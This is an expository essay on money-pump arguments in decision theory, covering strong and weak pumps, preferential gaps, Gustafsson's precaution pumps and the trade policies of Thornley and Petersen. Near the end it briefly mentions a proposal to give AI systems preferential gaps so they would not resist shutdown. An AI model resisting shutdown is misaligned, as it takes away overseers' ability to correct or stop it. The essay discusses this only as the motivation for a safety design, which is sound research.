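A strong pump shows that the agent's preferences among the traded options are not transitive. This holds even for an agent with preferential gaps, because the proof that transitive agents are immune to strong pumps does not assume completeness. The result applies only to the options traded, so the dean's candidate, who has cyclic preferences among three contracts, may still rank houses and holidays consistently.

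A pump that is only weak is harder to interpret, because a loop in preferences can also cause one. Suppose a coin toss will give the candidate contract A on heads and nothing on tails. Before the toss, the dean charges $20 to change the prize to C. If the coin lands heads, he charges $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate ends up with A and a $60 loss on heads, or with nothing and a $20 loss on tails. The pump is only weak because a lottery was resolved between the trades, but the candidate's preferences may still satisfy independence. Someone who prefers C to A can consistently prefer a ticket for C to a ticket for A with the same odds.

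This is why the tester should look for a strong pump first. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a weak pump suggests that they violate independence. In the die game, comparing the five relevant options (1A, 1B, 2A, 2B and nothing) in pairs takes ten questions. The answers cover only those options, since nobody can ask about every lottery.

Sometimes the trades show that independence is the condition the agent violates. The agent in the die game pays to swap 2A for 2B before the roll, then pays to swap 1B for 1A afterwards. These two preferences contradict independence even without assuming transitivity. The dean, by contrast, needed two trades after the toss to undo the one before it, because the candidate would never swap C for A directly.

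| Result | What it points to | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pump | Intransitive preferences among the traded options | Whether the agent changed its mind between trades |
| Only a weak pump, from an agent already found transitive | A violation of independence | Whether the agent ranks the prizes the same way before and after the draw |
| A payment to prevent later offers | A loop, a violation of independence or a preferential gap | The agent's answers about each pair of options |
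| No payment | Nothing yet | Whether the agent foresaw the trades, kept to a plan or could not rank the options |

None of these results shows which preference the agent should give up. The candidate can break the loop by reversing any one of the three preferences, which leaves A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B. All three rankings are transitive, and each puts a different contract first. The agent in the die game can likewise satisfy independence by coming to prefer either 1B or 2A. The most an agent would pay for each swap indicates how strongly it holds each preference, but a strong preference may still be the mistaken one.

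### Ignorance and false beliefs

Before blaming an agent's preferences, the tester should check whether it lost money because it lacked information. In the comments under *Money pumping*, one reply suggested taking the agent that demands about 10% extra in any exchange and selling it insurance for the next hundred trades.

Suppose each item is worth $10, and the agent believes that one exchange in ten destroys the item, when the true figure is one in a hundred. If the agent cares only about average returns, it will pay up to $100 for the insurance, which costs the seller about $10 on average. The agent's preferences may still satisfy all four axioms. If the tester tells the agent the true figure, the agent will pay no more than about $10.

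The tester can therefore correct the agent's beliefs about the items and the odds, then repeat the trades. If the loss disappears, those beliefs caused it. The candidate's loop would remain, since they already know the rank and salary of every contract.

A candidate that knows which offers are coming may avoid a loss even though its preferences still form a loop. If advance notice stops the loss, the tester needs to run a pump designed for agents with foresight before passing the candidate.

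### Whether an unlikely pump matters

When an agent fails the test, Gustafsson considers its preferences irrational even if it never meets an exploiter. He assumes that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. He calls the underlying idea "no rational luck".

If two candidates have the same circular preferences, but one has a corrupt dean and the other an honest one, only the first loses money. Yet it would be strange to call only the first irrational, since both think about the contracts in the same way. On this view, the number of times an exploiter can run a pump measures how much money the irrationality costs. A weak pump that could work only once is as good a sign of irrationality as the dean's pump.

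Gustafsson sets aside several practical objections. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that circular preferences might have good effects, and others have suggested that competition between exploiters would lower their prices. Gustafsson answers that his argument isn't about the effects of such preferences. He adds that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money.

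The principle also does not rule out every preference that could cost someone money. A tyrant might fine everyone with transitive preferences, but they would not be paying for something they could have kept by refusing his offers.

But the situation must be possible, and whether it is can be controversial. Many people have circular preferences about populations. They prefer a large population with excellent lives (A) to a vast one with lives barely worth living (Z). They prefer Z to A+, which consists of A plus a great many people whose lives are slightly worse than those in Z, and they prefer A+ to A.

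Some philosophers think a person could have come into existence only through the exact history that produced them. If so, no exploiter could arrange the offers, because the same extra people would have to come into existence by several routes. Gustafsson rejects this view of personal origins, comparing it to the claim that each person could die in only one way, which he finds implausible.

Armstrong treats exploitation as a practical threat. He sums up his results as "using alternate decision theories is bad for your wealth", and says a weak pump "might never happen again". In the comments, he observes that people abandon the axioms and are only moderately exploited. He concludes that decision methods that repeatedly face exploiters will come close to expected utility. An agent that rarely faces them is under much less pressure to do so.

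The best case for this view compares what the agent loses to the pump with what it would lose by changing its behaviour. Suppose the agent in the die game values the 33% chance of $27,000 at $10 more than the 34% chance of $24,000. It could avoid the pump by always taking the ticket it likes less, but by its own valuation it would lose $10 each time.

If the agent keeps choosing as before, it gains $10 in value whenever no exploiter is around. When an exploiter appears and charges $10 per trade, the agent loses an average of $13.40. The two policies break even when exploiters appear in 10/23.4 of the games, or about 43%. If exploiters are rarer than that, the agent does better by keeping its inconsistent preferences.

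Gustafsson can accept this calculation, because it shows only that the preferences are useful. The two views are compatible if Armstrong is advising an agent about its money and Gustafsson is judging the structure of its preferences. They conflict over whether an agent that will never meet an exploiter has a reason to change.

The case against an agent's preferences depends more heavily on situations it may never face when the pump is weak than when it is strong. Circular preferences, which allow a strong pump, cause trouble even without an exploiter, because the candidate cannot choose any contract without passing up one they prefer. An agent that violates independence, which allows a weak pump, has a favourite ticket before the roll and a favourite setting after it, and these conflict only when it faces both choices in the same game.

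### Inconsistent behaviour that nobody can exploit

Passing the test can be as hard to interpret as failing it. Invulnerability to money pumps would be a low standard by itself, since an agent can meet it by refusing every trade. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) formally defines invulnerability and adds a requirement called maximal opportunism.

Behaviour can provably satisfy both requirements and still break all the standard consistency assumptions. Recovering those assumptions requires two further conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that some of the agent's choices fit a single ranking of the options and obey the sure-thing principle. This principle, a close relative of independence, holds that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect which of them the agent prefers.

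Armstrong's theorems do not contradict this, because they assume that an agent accepts any trade for something it likes at least as much as what it has. Cubitt and Sugden study behaviour, which can also depend on what happened earlier.

An agent can avoid being pumped and still have inconsistent preferences. Suppose the dean's candidate resolves never to buy back a contract they have given up. They swap A for C and C for B, then refuse to pay for A. The dean's standard pump no longer works, but the candidate would still take A in a fresh choice between A and B, so their choices form a loop. Levy notes that the long-standing objections to money pumps likewise show how an agent can avoid the threat while remaining irrational.

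### Refusing to trade between unranked options

An agent can also escape strong pumps by refusing to trade options that it cannot rank. When a reader asked about such an agent, Armstrong agreed that a strong pump would not work on it, but said that declaring things incomparable is "often rather dumb". He asked whether someone whose house was flooding would grab certain things or refuse to choose because they couldn't compare them.

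Someone can be forced to choose between two things without preferring either. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who has time to save only one from a flood might pick up the album despite having a preferential gap between the two.

Because of such gaps, preferences can be safe from strong pumps without being transitive. They only need to avoid loops that include a strict preference, a condition called Suzumura consistency after the economist Kotaro Suzumura.

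Suppose someone likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, but cannot compare tea with juice. These preferences violate transitivity, but nobody can run a strong pump with the three drinks. Passing the test therefore shows that an agent's preferences are transitive only if the tester already knows that they are complete.

Someone who refuses all trades between options they can't compare can miss a gain. Suppose a person with an apple can swap it for an orange, and will then be able to swap the orange for an apple and a cent. If they refuse the first swap because they can't compare the fruits, they miss a free cent. Gustafsson's standard does not count missing a gain as exploitation.

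### Gustafsson's pumps against preferential gaps

Gustafsson argues that preferential gaps are irrational too, but his pumps work only against gaps that persist when one option gets slightly worse. A gap that behaves just like indifference does no harm. He notes that if we replaced every tie with a gap in an agent that satisfies all four axioms, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

He starts with his non-forcing pump, in which a person swaps an apple for an orange and then pays a cent to swap back. He calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump, and uses it to argue that a person who knows the offers should not make the first swap at all:

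1. Making both swaps is irrational, because the person pays for an apple they could have kept for free.
2. If their beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational.
3. The later choice cannot be, because the person prefers neither option and, by decision-tree separability, only the options still open matter.
4. The first swap must therefore be irrational. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person actually does later, so the swap is irrational even if they go on to keep the orange.

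To support the second step, he argues that people make choices one at a time, so a rule that forbade the sequence but allowed each choice in it could not guide anyone away from completing it.

The conclusion is a rule of precaution. An agent should avoid a choice that might lead to a soured version of what it can have now, if the choice cannot lead to anything it prefers. An agent that follows this rule is safe from the Single-Souring Money Pump, but Gustafsson uses the same rule to build the Precaution Money Pump. The exploiter makes up to four offers to someone with an apple, and accepting any of them ends the series. As before, the table starts with the last offer:

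| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap the apple for an orange, less 1 cent | Orange less 1 cent | Apple | Either |
| Third: swap the apple for an orange | Orange | Apple, or orange less 1 cent | Accept |
| Second: keep the apple for 2 cents | Apple less 2 cents | Orange | Either |
| First: keep the apple for 1 cent | Apple less 1 cent | Apple less 2 cents, or orange | Accept |

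At the third offer, refusing might leave the person with an orange and one cent less, and cannot lead to anything they prefer to the orange, so by the rule of precaution they would take the orange. At the first offer, refusing might lead them to pay 2 cents for the apple, and cannot lead to anything better than paying 1 cent. So they pay the cent, although they could have kept the apple for free by refusing all four offers.

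This pump is forcing and, like the Upfront Money Pump, needs only the weaker form of backward induction. Gustafsson also assumes that if a small loss on the apple leaves the person unable to compare the fruits, so does some small loss on the orange. If the gap in the person's preferences is wide enough, Gustafsson can repeat the scheme with gradually larger payments until the person pays a large sum at the start.

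One critic objects that the rule of precaution treats a gap like a tie. Suppose the person is almost certain that they would keep the apple at the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer then amounts to taking a lottery that almost certainly gives them an apple, with a tiny chance of a slightly worse orange. The rule requires them to choose the orange over this lottery. That makes sense if they like the two fruits equally, since the tiny risk breaks the tie. But if they can't compare the two, it is hard to see why a tiny risk should decide the choice.

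Gustafsson answers a similar objection about people who know in advance how they will choose. He points out that his argument for precaution makes no assumption about the person's beliefs, so it applies even if they are certain that they will choose harmlessly. The objection would succeed if people who had settled on a way to choose between unranked options were rationally required to follow it. He denies that they are, because such a requirement would violate separability.

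### Keeping both the gap and the money

Thornley replies with a policy that stops all these pumps. Under it, an agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It will not pay 2 cents after refusing to pay 1 cent to keep the apple, or accept an orange and the loss of a cent after refusing an orange alone. It ends up with an apple or an orange and has paid nothing.

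Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose it has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z:

1. Since the agent looked ahead, it would not have come this far if it preferred X to both Y and Z. Suppose it does not prefer X to Z.
2. The policy forbids Y if the agent prefers X to Y. This goes against a preference only if the agent also prefers Y to Z.
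3. In that case it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and so, by transitivity, X to Z. This contradicts the first step.

The policy is a form of the mild plan-keeping that Gustafsson allows but does not think rationality requires. Thornley doesn't need rationality to require it, because his question is whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. He argues that a system with incomplete preferences has good reason to adopt a policy that has no downside for it. He later became less sure that such systems would know the offers in advance. If they don't, he allowed, money pumps may give some reason to expect them to have transitive preferences after all.

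Sami Petersen turned this kind of policy into a formal rule in 2023. Thornley had proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps so that they would not resist shutdown, and critics had objected that the gaps would lead to avoidable losses. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers whole plans, discards any that is worse than another plan it could have followed, and may choose freely among the rest.

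Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. His proofs cover agents that use backward induction and agents that choose naively, although for naive agents he assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it. The proofs require Suzumura consistency but not transitivity. Unlike a person who refuses every unranked trade, someone who follows the rule does not miss the free cent. They swap the apple for the orange, then either keep the orange or take the apple and the cent.

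An agent that refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it chooses an orange over an apple and a cent, and is then unexpectedly offered just an apple. The rule requires it to keep the orange, because it has already turned down the apple with the cent, which was better than the apple alone, and to an observer this looks like a preference for oranges.

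Petersen shows that this effect has a limit when new offers arrive unexpectedly. If the agent can compare options within groups but not between them, it always remains free to choose among the best options from different groups. A critic replied that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen answered that the agent may choose differently when it faces the same options afresh, so nobody can predict its next choice from a preference inferred from the last one.

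### Recognising a preferential gap

A tester can look for a gap by offering an agent the same choice repeatedly, starting fresh each time. If the agent sometimes takes the orange and sometimes the apple, and still does so when the apple comes with an extra cent, the cent has not broken a tie, which suggests a gap. An agent with complete preferences could give the same answers if it liked the orange and the apple equally in both cases, but its preferences would then violate transitivity, because it prefers the apple with the cent to the apple without it.

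Economists and philosophers have often used such small changes to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify three versions of the argument and the exact conditions under which each reveals incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and suggest that any obstacle arises when the underlying preferences are complete. The example of the apple and the orange fits this conclusion, because the agent's answers violate transitivity if it regards the fruits as equally good, but may be harmless if it has a preference gap between them.

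The tester should also give the agent time to compare the options. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the answer. Someone who has never compared two careers does not yet show a gap, because a gap exists only if they would still rank neither at least as high as the other after comparing them.

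*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) considers a person who is unwilling to judge either a career in law or a career as a clarinettist at least as good as the other. Their preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what they prefer. If it is indeterminate, several complete rankings may fit the person equally well, and their refusal to choose between the careers would not show that their preferences are incomplete.

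The order of testing used here (completeness, then transitivity, then independence) works best when the axioms fail one at a time. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in data on choices under uncertainty. Most existing theories relax either completeness or transitivity, but not both. Theorists have shown that preferences can coherently have both gaps and strict cycles, but no one has yet built such preferences into the standard models of risk and uncertainty or tested them against data.

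Gaps in an agent's preferences also limit the newest pumps. Elga and Gustafsson's pump for ambiguity-averse agents relies on the agent liking one of two bets on the known urn at least as much as the other. If the agent could not compare those bets after learning whether the balls match, their argument would not show which colour the exploiter should use.
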